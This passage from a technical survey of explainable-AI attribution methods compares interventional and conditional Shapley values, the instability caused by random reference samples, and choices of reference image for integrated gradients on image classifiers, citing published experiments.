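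That shift doesn't shrink as the rare rows become rarer. The weight rule from the hiring example doesn't apply, because conditioning discards the common rows. A row with almost no weight in the full sample can then make up half of the rows that remain.

Conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists, and this explains another example that Sundararajan and Najmi draw from the table. They argue that conditional attributions fail to add up when two models are added together. When they add the value of feature 1 to the score, each feature receives 13.25. They compare this with 22.5 for feature 2 under the original score and 0 under the added part, but those two figures treat each part as a model with only one feature. With both features listed throughout, feature 2 receives 11.25 under the original score and 2 under the added part, which add up to 13.25.

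In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive the same dependence for a feature and its exact copy. Suppose a score is the product of two independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and both are 1 for the explained point. Each feature receives an attribution of 1/2. If the analyst also lists a copy of feature 2, the paper's formulas give 2/3 to feature 1 and 1/6 each to feature 2 and its copy. More data would not remove this dependence, because the example has no sparse region.

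### The diabetes patients

To see whether these problems occur in practice, Sundararajan and Najmi used a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. It has ten features: age, sex, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. They trained a linear model on three quarters of the data to predict how far the disease would progress in a year, using lasso, which sets weak coefficients to zero. Only three features had nonzero coefficients: 399 for BMI, 291 for the fifth serum measurement and 4.9 for blood pressure. The model explained 35% of the variance.

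They then compared attributions for 20 patients. Shapley values computed with a single reference point were zero for the seven features the model doesn't use, as the method guarantees, but conditional Shapley assigned those features nonzero attributions.

Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. For a patient whose predicted progression is 40 points above average, for example, age, sex and BMI would each receive 4. The noise hardly affects a linear model's predictions, but it makes every value unique, even for sex, where each patient previously shared a value with a large share of the others.

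One remedy is to accept rows that almost match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting two values as equal if they differed by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. They found that the attributions changed with this threshold, and they had no clear way to choose it.

A rough calculation shows why a wider window helps only a little. Suppose the features were independent and bell-shaped. On average, a patient would then have this many matches among the 331 training patients:

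| Window | One known feature | Two known | Three known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 19 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 37 | 4 | 0.5 |

After conditioning on three features, most patients would have no match but themselves, so the remaining seven features could receive no credit in that order. There would be more matches if the features were correlated, and fewer for an unusual patient. A much wider matching window would also give more matches, but it would treat quite different patients as the same.

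The diabetes model is a regression, but the matching procedure works the same way on a classifier's score because it requires only one number per row. If a classifier gives a patient a probability of 0.8 and the average is 0.3, each of ten unique feature values receives (0.8 − 0.3)/10 = 0.05. As in the hiring example, the misplaced credit is limited for probabilities but not for log-odds.

### Errors from assumptions and errors from sparse data

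Analysts often replace exact matching with a statistical model of the missing features or a simplifying assumption about them. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the resulting error into two parts. Structural bias comes from a false assumption, such as independence between features, and remains however much data the analyst has. Observation bias comes from having too little data. Stronger assumptions often reduce observation bias but increase structural bias.

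They treat exact conditional Shapley values as correct, so they count any difference between interventional and conditional Shapley values as structural bias, even where the interventional attributions describe the model perfectly.

Their experiments used a regression model for hourly bike rentals and a classifier that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000, trained on 32,561 census records. To measure how often common methods use out-of-distribution points, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones. They counted a point as out-of-distribution if this classifier scored it below 0.3.

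| Source of the missing values | Bike rentals | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Another real row (interventional Shapley) | 54% | 45% |
| One fixed reference point | 67% | 76% |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 76% | 69% |
| Uniform random values | 87% | 90% |

Interventional Shapley had the lowest failure rate on both datasets, but about half of its points still failed. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they depend on the cut-off of 0.3, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many real rows fall below it.

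The census data also contained working time twice, in hours and in minutes per week. Interventional Shapley credited only the hours. A conditional method credited both, though not equally, using a neural network to estimate the average score from any set of known features. The zero for minutes is correct as a description of which column the classifier uses, although Zhao and colleagues count it as an error. The unequal split is an error even by the conditional standard, since the two columns contain the same information.

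Sparse data affected the conditional method more than the interventional one. Zhao and colleagues compared attributions from samples of 10 to 10,000 rows with those from the full training set. The interventional attributions stabilized by about 1,000 rows. On the census data, the conditional attributions were still much further from their full-data values at 10,000 rows.

The most direct test of sparse regions added a feature of pure noise. Its values were usually near 0, but about one row in a thousand had a value near 10. Even with the full training set, the conditional method gave the noise high importance when explaining rows with these rare values, although the correct attribution was zero. The census training set would have contained only about 33 such rows, too few for the network to learn that the value was irrelevant.

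Other ways of estimating conditional Shapley values are also less accurate for unusual cases. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, simulated 1,000 training rows with eight correlated features, so that the true attributions were known. Every estimation method had its largest errors on the same test rows, those furthest from the centre of the training data. Even methods that assumed the correct family of distributions did worse there. Part of this pattern arises because Olsen measured absolute errors, and extreme predictions leave more credit to divide among the features. Most methods still identified the most influential features, so a rough ranking may be usable even where the exact values are inaccurate.

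*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* found a similar weakness in models that assess risks such as bad credit and fraud. It compared fast approximations of eight Shapley variants with slower, more thorough calculations. On average, the two methods agreed on the most important feature 80% of the time for interventional Shapley and 63% of the time for a conditional version that weighted nearby rows more heavily.

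### What conditioning protects against

The case for conditioning is strongest when the model changes only where there are no data. Lin and colleagues compare two logistic regressions with four features, in which features 1 and 2 are always equal. One model has coefficients of 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other has 0, 5, 3 and 1. They make the same prediction for every possible person. For someone with a value of 1 for both features, where the average is 0, the log-odds attributions to these two features are:

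| Model | Interventional: feature 1 | Interventional: feature 2 | Conditional: feature 1 | Conditional: feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients 5 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Coefficients 0 and 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the simulations, conditional attributions were almost the same for both models, while interventional ones could differ widely. The advantage of conditional attributions shrank as the correlation between the two features weakened, because the models then disagreed on more real inputs.

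Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For $n$ features, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the Shapley attributions is at most $2\sqrt n$ times the largest change in the model's score. For interventional Shapley, that largest change is taken over all inputs, including impossible ones, while for conditional Shapley it is taken only over realistic inputs. In the two-cluster experiment, retraining mainly changed the scores in nearly empty regions, and conditioning largely excludes such changes.

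This protection also matters when someone wants to deceive an auditor. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real people's data but not on the hybrid points that KernelSHAP creates, so the interventional attributions make the models look fair. Exact conditional Shapley would not use those points.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that conditioning can also work better for unusual cases. They tested outlier detection on 10,000 generated points with 20 features. In the outlier they show, the first five features broke correlations that held in 99% of the data, and conditional Shapley correctly gave these features the largest attributions. Across the test, interventional Shapley failed to do so in a quarter of the explanations when the data had minimal noise, and in two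 thirds when it had more. The test suits conditional Shapley because correctness is defined by the correlations in the data, not by the detector's internal workings.

### The price of that protection

The same theory from Lin and colleagues favours interventional Shapley when the explained point changes slightly. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the model's score can change with its input. If the explained point moves a distance $\delta$, the attributions change by at most

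$$2\sqrt n\,L\,\delta\ \text{ (interventional)},\qquad 2\sqrt n\,(L+2BM)\,\delta\ \text{ (conditional)}.$$

$B$ is again the largest possible absolute score. $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features can change as the known ones change. $M$ is needed because moving the explained point also changes which people count as similar to it.

If the features are independent, $M$ is zero and the two limits are equal. Strong correlation widens the gap between them. For the logistic regression with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, $L$ is about 1.5. Lin and colleagues' formula for normally distributed data puts $L+2BM$ at about 2.6 when the correlation between features 1 and 2 is 0.5, and at about 11.5 when it is 0.99. These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they are often far too high. In the simulations, though, the largest changes were also greater for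 conditional attributions than for interventional ones.

Exact row matching is an extreme case. Changing one value slightly, even by a rounding error, can reduce the matching rows from hundreds to one, so no finite $M$ exists and the conditional limit no longer applies. This happened when Sundararajan and Najmi added noise to the diabetes data. The guarantee against model changes in empty regions still holds fully, because the procedure uses only real rows.

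A smoother estimate of the conditional distribution reduces sensitivity to noise, but it may produce unrealistic values and so lose some of the protection against model changes. For their main guarantees, Lin and colleagues assume the analyst can calculate the conditional averages exactly.

### Two questions about the same score

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". Sarpong and Commey describe how much researchers disagree about which to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional Shapley for almost all purposes, because conditioning treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland recommend conditioning for risk management, because interventional Shapley uses the model's scores for implausible inputs.

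Part of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. A developer who wants to know whether a loan classifier uses postcode should use interventional Shapley, which gives postcode zero credit if the classifier doesn't use it. Someone studying whether postcode reveals information about applicants' scores should use conditional Shapley, since postcode may be a proxy for income even if the classifier never sees it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* similarly treats the two versions as measures of different quantities, neither of which is always preferable.

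Conditioning can also hide behaviour that an auditor needs to see. In the hiring example, it would credit being male with only 0.03, because every good lifter in the population is a man and the calculation never uses the score for a woman who lifts well.

Users may not notice when they have the wrong type of explanation. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with and without explanations. Neither conditional nor interventional explanations improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while interventional explanations had a small and uncertain effect on confidence.

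A compromise is to keep the hybrid points but give less weight to those in sparse regions. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) does this by weighting scores by the density of the data, and proves that the method resists manipulation in low-density regions. However, the attributions no longer divide the score itself, and the analyst has to estimate the density, which is difficult where data are scarce.

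The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley is hardest for unusual people. An applicant with a rare combination of age, income and work history has few matches in the data, so conditional Shapley has few rows to average. Interventional Shapley combines the applicant's values with other people's, which tends to produce points far from the training data, where the classifier has to extrapolate. Switching to conditional Shapley replaces that extrapolation with a guess about the missing features based on the few matching rows.

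## Four tabular datasets: different draws of the reference sample

Whether analysts use interventional or conditional Shapley, the rows of the reference sample still have to be chosen, and software often picks them at random. Baniecki and colleagues note that parts of the SHAP package cut any dataset of more than 100 rows down to 100 random ones, so two analysts can easily compare the same applicant with different sets of people. Hwang and colleagues measured how much this changes the explanation when the model, the applicant and the score stay the same. They use the term "explanation multiplicity" for the problem that the same method can give substantially different explanations of the same case from one run to the next. On one credit dataset, the feature with the largest attribution differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs.

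### Five draws of 100 rows

The experiments used four datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Rows | Features | Cases explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | Income above 50,000 dollars | 45,960 | 8 | 9,192 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Serious delinquency within two years | 45,000 | 10 | 9,000 |
| German Credit | Bad credit risk | 988 | 16 | 198 |
| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 392 | 8 | 79 |

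On each dataset, Hwang and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier: a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a simple neural network and the FT-Transformer, which adapts the neural network design used in language models to tables. They drew 100 reference rows from the training data, explained every test case, and repeated this with four more random seeds. The five runs give ten pairs of explanations per test case, or 90,000 pairs for Give Me Some Credit. The results below come from KernelSHAP.

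A second set of runs kept the reference sample fixed and retrained the classifier with different seeds, to separate the effect of changing the model from that of changing the reference sample. Retraining generally changed the attributions more than redrawing the reference sample did on the two small datasets, but redrawing changed them more on the two large ones. A larger training set reduces the variation between retrained classifiers but not the variation between reference samples of 100 rows.

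### Measures and random yardsticks

Hwang and colleagues measured disagreement in three ways. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of attributions. Top-three distance compares the sets of three top-ranked features, ignoring the sizes of their attributions. It is 0 if the sets match, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. Rank-biased overlap compares the full rankings but gives more weight to the top ranks. With ten features, swapping the first and second gives a distance of 0.1, while swapping the ninth and tenth gives 0.005.

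Some disagreement is inevitable, so Hwang and colleagues set a random yardstick for each measure. For Euclidean distance, they imagine dividing a total attribution $T$ among the features at random, with feature $i$ receiving a share $m_i$ on average. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between two such divisions is

$$D=T\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(1-\sum_i m_i^2\big)}{1+\kappa}},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ keeps each division closer to the average shares. They set $T$ to 0.4 and let the leading third of the features (rounded down) share 60–80% of it equally on average, with the rest shared equally among the others. They try several values of $\kappa$ and take the lowest result. For ten features, this gives a distance of 0.125.

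For rankings, they make two scrambled copies of one feature order using the Mallows model, in which each pair of features in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by $q$. The yardstick is the average distance between two such copies at $q=0.3$, the mildest setting they tried.

Hwang and colleagues chose the settings for these random baselines to match the variability they had observed, so the baselines are not independent standards. The top-three baseline is also below 0.5, so any pair of runs whose top-three sets differ by even one feature exceeds it. The reported 49% of pairs above the baseline is therefore just the share of pairs in which the top three changed. That is less often than under the mildest random scrambling, $q=0.3$, where the Mallows formula implies that two rankings would have different top-three sets 57% of the time. The raw frequencies are more informative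 than the comparison with chance.

### How often the top feature changes

With random reference rows, the top three features changed most often for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. For each applicant, Hwang and colleagues identified the feature with the largest average attribution, ignoring signs, over the five runs. That feature ranked first in 70.2% of runs with random rows and in 80.3% with compressed samples, whose rows are selected more carefully. On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature identified this way ranked first in about 96–97% of runs with either method.

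| Dataset | Reference rows | Top feature differs between two runs | Top feature changes at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | Random | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Compressed | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| German Credit | Random | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| German Credit | Compressed | 4.9% | 10.1% |
| Diabetes | Random | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Diabetes | Compressed | 7.3% | 15.2% |

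The figures for Give Me Some Credit cover 9,000 applicants but only five draws per method, so one odd draw could affect thousands of explanations. A single odd draw can't account for the whole result, though. If one draw disagreed with the other four and those four agreed, 40% of pairs would differ. Among applicants whose top feature changed at all, about 63% of pairs differed with random rows and 52% with compressed samples. Five draws are still too few to say precisely how much compression helped.

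With random rows, the set of the top two features also changed in 52.6% of pairs, so the changes were not limited to swaps between third and fourth place.

Rankings were generally more stable for confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) than for predictions close to 0.5. On Give Me Some Credit, however, several classifiers showed the reverse.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a German Credit applicant whom the FT-Transformer gave a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. The top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another. Over five runs, the attribution to existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs, whereas the median applicant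 in the dataset had three features that were there in at least four.

### Small distances, different rankings

Judged by Euclidean distance, the same explanations look stable. With 100 or more reference rows, at most about 0.2% of pairs exceeded the yardstick in any of the tests. An invented example shows how the ranking can still change completely:

| Feature | Attribution in run 1 | Attribution in run 2 |
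|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| D | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| E | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| F | 0.015 | 0.020 |

The attributions in both runs add up to the same total, and none changes by more than 0.005. The distance between the two runs is only 0.008, yet the top three features are all different. The six features matter about equally, which a reader can see from the attribution values but not from a list of the top three.

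The distance yardstick is especially lenient for Give Me Some Credit. Its total of 0.4 is an average over the four datasets, but only 6.7% of the borrowers in this dataset became seriously delinquent, so most scores are low and the attributions are probably small too. Even with 25 reference rows, no pair of runs exceeded the yardstick for either neural network, compared with up to 32% of pairs on ACS Income.

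### Larger samples

The obvious remedy is to use more reference rows. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) had found that SHAP values and rankings for deep learning models became steadier as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. It recommended using as many rows as possible, even the whole training set, after a trial with about 100 rows to estimate how much computation this would take, but it did not establish how many rows are enough.

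Hwang and colleagues tested samples of up to 1,600 rows. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features changed in 49% of pairs of random 100-row samples and still changed in 19% of pairs with 1,600 rows. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so sixteen times as many rows cut it only to a quarter. Two features can still swap places if their attributions differ by less than the remaining error. Disagreement didn't fall with every increase in sample size.

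As the reference sample grows, computing time rises faster than the benefit. KernelSHAP combines each reference row with each combination of features it tests, so 100 rows and 1,024 combinations require about 100,000 classifier scores per applicant. One such run over 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or about ten seconds per applicant. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take just under three minutes per applicant. That is practical for a lender explaining one refusal, but slow for a study of thousands of people.

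### Other sources of noise

Adding reference rows can't remove the noise from sampling combinations of features. Give Me Some Credit has ten features and therefore only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, and Hwang and colleagues let KernelSHAP test that many. The instability on this dataset therefore comes from the reference rows. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 combinations, of which KernelSHAP tested at most 1,024. The seeds that controlled the reference rows did not fully control which combinations were sampled.

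One test isolates the second source, the sampling of feature combinations. Hwang and colleagues used all the training rows as the reference sample, so every run had the same rows. On Diabetes, where the software tested every combination, the disagreement rounded to zero. On German Credit, the top three features still changed in about 9–13% of pairs for the two neural networks, which must be due to sampling combinations. With 100 random rows, the figure for the FT-Transformer was 28%. The reference rows probably caused much of the difference, but the two kinds of noise aren't simply additive.

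Sampling combinations becomes a bigger problem as the number of features grows. Hwang and colleagues also explained predictions for 84 cases from a heart arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, again using 1,024 combinations. The software kept ten features in each explanation, and two runs typically shared about five. The top three changed in 78–84% of pairs of runs. These results don't show how much of the disagreement came from the choice of reference rows, because the software tested only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

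Switching to conditional Shapley does not remove the instability either. On Diabetes, the top feature changed at least once for 10–13% of patients with conditional attributions, compared with 14–17% with interventional attributions. Conditioning may not explain the improvement, because the conditional method used all 313 training rows and 1,000 simulated samples, while the interventional one used 100 rows.

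### Compressed samples

Instead of drawing more rows, an analyst can choose the same number more carefully. Baniecki and colleagues call their approach "compress then explain". It selects real rows that represent the full dataset as closely as possible, then passes them to ordinary SHAP or IG software as the reference sample. The measure of closeness is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)=\sup_h\left|\,\mathbb{E}_p\,h(X)-\mathbb{E}_q\,h(X)\,\right|,$$

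where $p$ is the full data, $q$ is the smaller sample and $h$ ranges over a family of smooth functions of limited size. If the discrepancy is small, every function in the family has nearly the same average over both sets of rows. This should also hold for a classifier's score if the score varies in a similarly smooth way.

The algorithm, kernel thinning, repeatedly halves the dataset. It pairs up the rows and splits each pair between the two halves, choosing which row goes where so that the halves stay similar. It uses neither the classifier nor the class labels, so an analyst can reuse the compressed sample for several models. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second.

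Baniecki and colleagues' error bound for compression is false as printed, so the support for the method is experimental. On Give Me Some Credit, compression reduced average error, compared with random samples of the same size, by 39% for KernelSHAP and 32% for Permutation SHAP, which samples the orders in which features switch. By the square-root rule, an analyst would need 2.7 and 2.2 times as many random rows, respectively, to get the same reductions. Baniecki and colleagues similarly estimate that compression often matches the accuracy of a random sample two to three times as large.

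That reduction in rows also helps explain why compression didn't stabilise the rankings in Hwang and colleagues' tests. If 100 compressed rows work as well as 200 or 300 random ones, some instability should remain, since even 1,600 random rows did not remove it. On the two small datasets, the top feature changed at least once for slightly more people with compressed samples than with random ones. The differences were three patients and four credit applicants, so they are weak evidence that compression made the rankings less stable.

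Compression did worse than random sampling for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit. The tree's top three features differed from the full-sample result in 16% of comparisons with compressed rows and 6% with random rows. This may be because compression matches the averages of smooth functions, while a tree's score jumps. But Baniecki and colleagues found gains for boosted trees, so jumps alone may not be enough to make compression fail.

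Hwang and colleagues also tried stratified samples, taking 20 rows from each fifth of the predicted probabilities, but this didn't solve the problem either. Across random, compressed and stratified samples, the top three features on Give Me Some Credit changed in 10–65% of pairs, depending on the classifier and the method.

### K-means summaries

The SHAP documentation suggests k-means as another way to shrink a large reference sample. K-means groups the rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average. The software then rounds each feature to the nearest value that occurs in the data, but the resulting combination of values may not match any real person.

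These summaries changed little from run to run in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, but the attributions were often far from those calculated with all the training rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the differences from the full-sample result were:

| Reference sample | Average distance, by classifier | Top three differ, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random rows | 0.006–0.010 | 6% |
| 100 compressed rows | 0.006–0.009 | 16% |
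| 100 k-means averages | 0.026–0.051 | 89% |

Across all five classifiers, k-means gave a different top three features in 78–90% of comparisons. The decision-tree figures are the most trustworthy. For some neural networks, the sampled and full-data runs produced different model outputs, by up to 0.22 for the FT-Transformer, so the reference rows may not fully explain why the top features changed.

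Averaging a cluster discards the variation within it. Suppose a cluster contains ten borrowers, nine with no late payments and one with three. The average is 0.3, which rounds to 0. If the classifier assigns a risk of 0.05 to borrowers without late payments and 0.55 to those with them, the cluster's true average score is 0.10, but the summary's score is 0.05. Compared with this cluster, an applicant with no late payments should receive an attribution of −0.05 for that feature but receives 0. If every run produces similar clusters, every run repeats the error, and the attributions look stable.

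Hwang and colleagues treat a k-means summary as a different reference population rather than as a source of error. That is fair, but it doesn't help a user who wanted a comparison with all past borrowers and ran k-means only to save time.

The weights can distort the comparison further. KernelSHAP weights each average by the size of its cluster, while Permutation SHAP weights them all equally. K-means can put a single extreme row in a cluster of its own. In a training set of 36,000 rows, that row should have a weight of 1/36,000. As one of 100 equally weighted averages, it has a weight of 1/100, which is 360 times too large.

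### Training rows or all rows

Analysts must also choose whether to draw reference rows from the training data alone or from the training and test data together. *RelShap* claims that this choice matters little when the training and test distributions match, but it gives no measurements to support the claim.

A calculation suggests that the claim is right for an ordinary random split. The German Credit data in *RelShap* consist of 800 training rows and 200 test rows, so adding the test rows replaces only a fifth of the weight, and the two groups differ only by chance. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the attributions to one feature from single reference rows. By the weight rule from the hiring example, switching from the training rows to all 1,000 typically changes the average attribution by

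$$0.2\,s\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{1}{800}}\approx 0.016\,s.$$

A random sample of 100 rows has a typical error of about $0.1\,s$, roughly six times as large. Which 100 rows the software draws therefore matters more than whether it draws them from the training data or from all the data. The calculation doesn't apply if the test data come from a later year or a different group of customers.

### Rare rows in random draws

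A random draw can include unusual rows by chance, although neither Hwang and colleagues nor Baniecki and colleagues deliberately added any to the reference sample. Suppose one training row in 1,000 belongs to a rare group. A random sample of 100 rows misses the group about 90% of the time. If it includes one such row, the group has ten times its proper weight, and that row can shift an attribution by up to 0.02 on the probability scale. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance between the random-sample and full-sample results was at most 0.010 for every classifier, so a single unusual row could have a larger effect than the sample's average error.

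Hwang and colleagues do not report which rows caused the rankings to change. The changes could come from many small differences between ordinary rows, a few influential outliers, or both. If the software stores a separate interventional attribution for each reference row, leaving out one row at a time and averaging the rest would show whether the top feature depends on a few rows.

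## Image classifiers: blank images, real images and straight-line blends

Analysts usually draw reference points for tabular classifiers from real rows, but the conventional IG reference point for image classifiers is an all-black image, which resembles almost nothing in the training data. It also represents missing information poorly, because black can be part of the object.

### Why black pixels receive no credit

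IG multiplies each pixel's average derivative by $x_i-x'_i$, the difference between its values in the photograph and in the reference image. If the pixel is black in both, the difference is zero and so is the attribution, however strongly the classifier relies on it. Kavak and Wachinger call this "baseline blindness" and show it with a photograph of a ski mask, where IG with a black reference misses dark parts of the mask.

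The zero attribution is correct in a narrow sense, because the pixel is equally dark in both images and so cannot account for the difference between their scores. But someone asking why the classifier recognised a ski mask doesn't think of black as the absence of a mask.

Changing the path rarely gives credit to a pixel that has the same value in the reference and the final image. If a path moves each pixel from its reference value to its final value without reversing direction, as the straight line and Shapley's one-at-a-time switching both do, that pixel never changes and gets no credit. A path that brightens the pixel and then darkens it again can give it credit, but the amount depends on the path chosen.

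An all-zero reference isn't always black. Many image pipelines rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so black is −1 and zero is mid-grey. Mid-grey pixels, rather than black ones, then match the reference and get no attribution.

### Grey, blurred, noisy and real images

Each alternative to black assumes something different about what an image looks like when information is missing:

| Reference image | Assumption | Main weakness |
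|---|---|---|
| A single colour | A missing pixel has that colour | Pixels of that colour receive no credit |
| A blurred copy of the photograph | Only fine detail is missing | Smooth areas, such as sky, receive little credit |
| Random noise | Missing pixels vary independently of their neighbours | The image looks like no photograph |
| Many training images | A missing pixel looks like the same spot in other photographs | Differences in background also receive credit |

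The average training image can be atypical of the training set, though it seems a natural choice for a single-colour reference. Sarpong and Commey note that for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the average is a uniform grey. A blurred copy of the input looks more like a photograph, but the classifier may still recognise the object in it. If a sharp image of a dog scores 0.9 and the blurred copy scores 0.6, the IG attributions sum to only 0.3.

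Some values in a noise image can match the photograph by chance. Kavak and Wachinger draw each value from a standard normal distribution, then clip it to the range from −1 to 1. About 16% of the values end up at exactly −1, which is black, so with one noise image about 16% of the colour values in a black region still receive no credit. With 16 independent noise images, almost every value differs from black in at least one.

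Expected gradients averages IG over training images:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The software usually draws one training image $x'$ and one random position $\alpha$ on the line, calculates one gradient there, and repeats. A hundred gradients can therefore use a hundred different reference images.

Even after averaging over reference images, a pixel in a linear model gets zero attribution if its colour is average for its position, because its positive and negative differences from the reference images cancel. In a deep network, the derivative that weights these differences varies from one straight-line blend to another, so the weighted differences seldom cancel exactly.

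### Local Path Integration

In 2023, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, proposed using only training images from the neighbourhood of the explained image. They argue that a distant reference can give misleading attributions because the line to it crosses regions where the classifier behaves differently. Their example is a function of two features:

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1+3x_2 & \text{if both are at most 1},\\ 3x_1+x_2 & \text{if both are above 1},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

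With (0,0) as the reference point, IG gives features 1 and 2 attributions of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5,1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4,4). At both points, a small change in feature 1 affects the output three times as much as the same change in feature 2, so Yang and colleagues consider the attributions at (1.5,1.5) counter-intuitive. They are still correct as a comparison with (0,0), because feature 2 caused most of the change in the output along the first part of the line from (0,0).

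A nearby reference point only partly solves the problem. Yang and colleagues' proof omits the factor $x_i-x'_i$, which still affects IG's result. For example, if the reference point for (1.5,1.5) is (1.4,1.1), both points lie in the region where feature 1 has the larger weight, but IG attributes 0.3 to feature 1 and 0.4 to feature 2 because feature 2 differs more between the two points.

To find neighbours, the method records the classifier's scores for every training image and groups images with similar scores into clusters. It then divides the cluster containing the image being explained into smaller clusters. The image nearest the centre of each smaller cluster becomes a reference, weighted by that cluster's size. The neighbourhoods are not very local, because Yang and colleagues used only nine for one classifier and seven for the other, so each covers the equivalent of more than 100 of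 ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The comparison used deletion and insertion tests on 50,000 ImageNet images. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how fast the class score falls, so a lower average score is better. Insertion starts from an image without the photograph's pixels and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher average score is better. Integrated gradients (IG) used 20 steps along one line, while expected gradients and Local Path Integration used 20 reference images with one step each.

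| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Gradient at the photograph | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| IG, black reference | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

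Local Path Integration beat expected gradients in all four columns, though only slightly on deletion. On a combined measure for ResNet-34, it did better with five reference images than expected gradients did with 20. The plain gradient had a much better deletion score than Local Path Integration on ResNet-34, although Yang and colleagues say that Local Path Integration consistently outperformed all related methods. IG with a black reference had a worse deletion score on ResNet-34 than a random ranking.

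Expected gradients might compare a husky with cars, flowers and buildings, while Local Path Integration uses local references, which are mostly images that the classifier scores similarly, such as other dogs. Yang and colleagues say that expected gradients overestimates the importance of the background. But if the classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, the background is important, and local references that also contain snow would hide this.

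### Noise against photographs

Kavak and Wachinger's experiments are more recent and cover three image datasets and two classifiers, but they do not include Local Path Integration. These are the averages for IG along straight lines from different references:

| Reference | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Training images (expected gradients) | 0.174 | 0.372 |
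| One noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Noise images did surprisingly well, given how little they resemble photographs. A single noise image did better than the training images on deletion but worse on insertion, while 16 noise images did better on both. The comparison with 16 is uneven because that version used 100 steps for each noise image, or 16 times as many in total as the single-image version. Still, these results don't support the idea that a reference image must look realistic.

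### Blends of photographs

Ward and colleagues prefer the straight line because it usually stays closer to the data, as it did in the two-cluster experiment, but this does not hold for photographs. *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space* (2020) compares a straight-line blend of two images to a film's cross-dissolve, in which one picture fades out as the other fades in. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (2016) describes the resulting "ghosting artifacts" as a sign that the blend has left the set of natural images.

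Suppose every training image is a black row with one white dot, which can be anywhere. A straight-line blend from an image with the dot on the left to one with the dot on the right has two grey dots at its halfway point. It never passes through the natural intermediate image, which has one white dot in the middle.

With black as 0 and white as 1, the two-dot blend is 0.71 away from the nearest training image. The hybrid points that Shapley would use have either two white dots or none, and each is 1 away. The straight line therefore stays closer to the training data than the hybrids do, but still not close to it.

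When two images belong to the same class, classifiers often assign the blends between them to that class too. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified ship images in a test set. For 89% of the pairs, the classifier predicted "ship" along the entire line.

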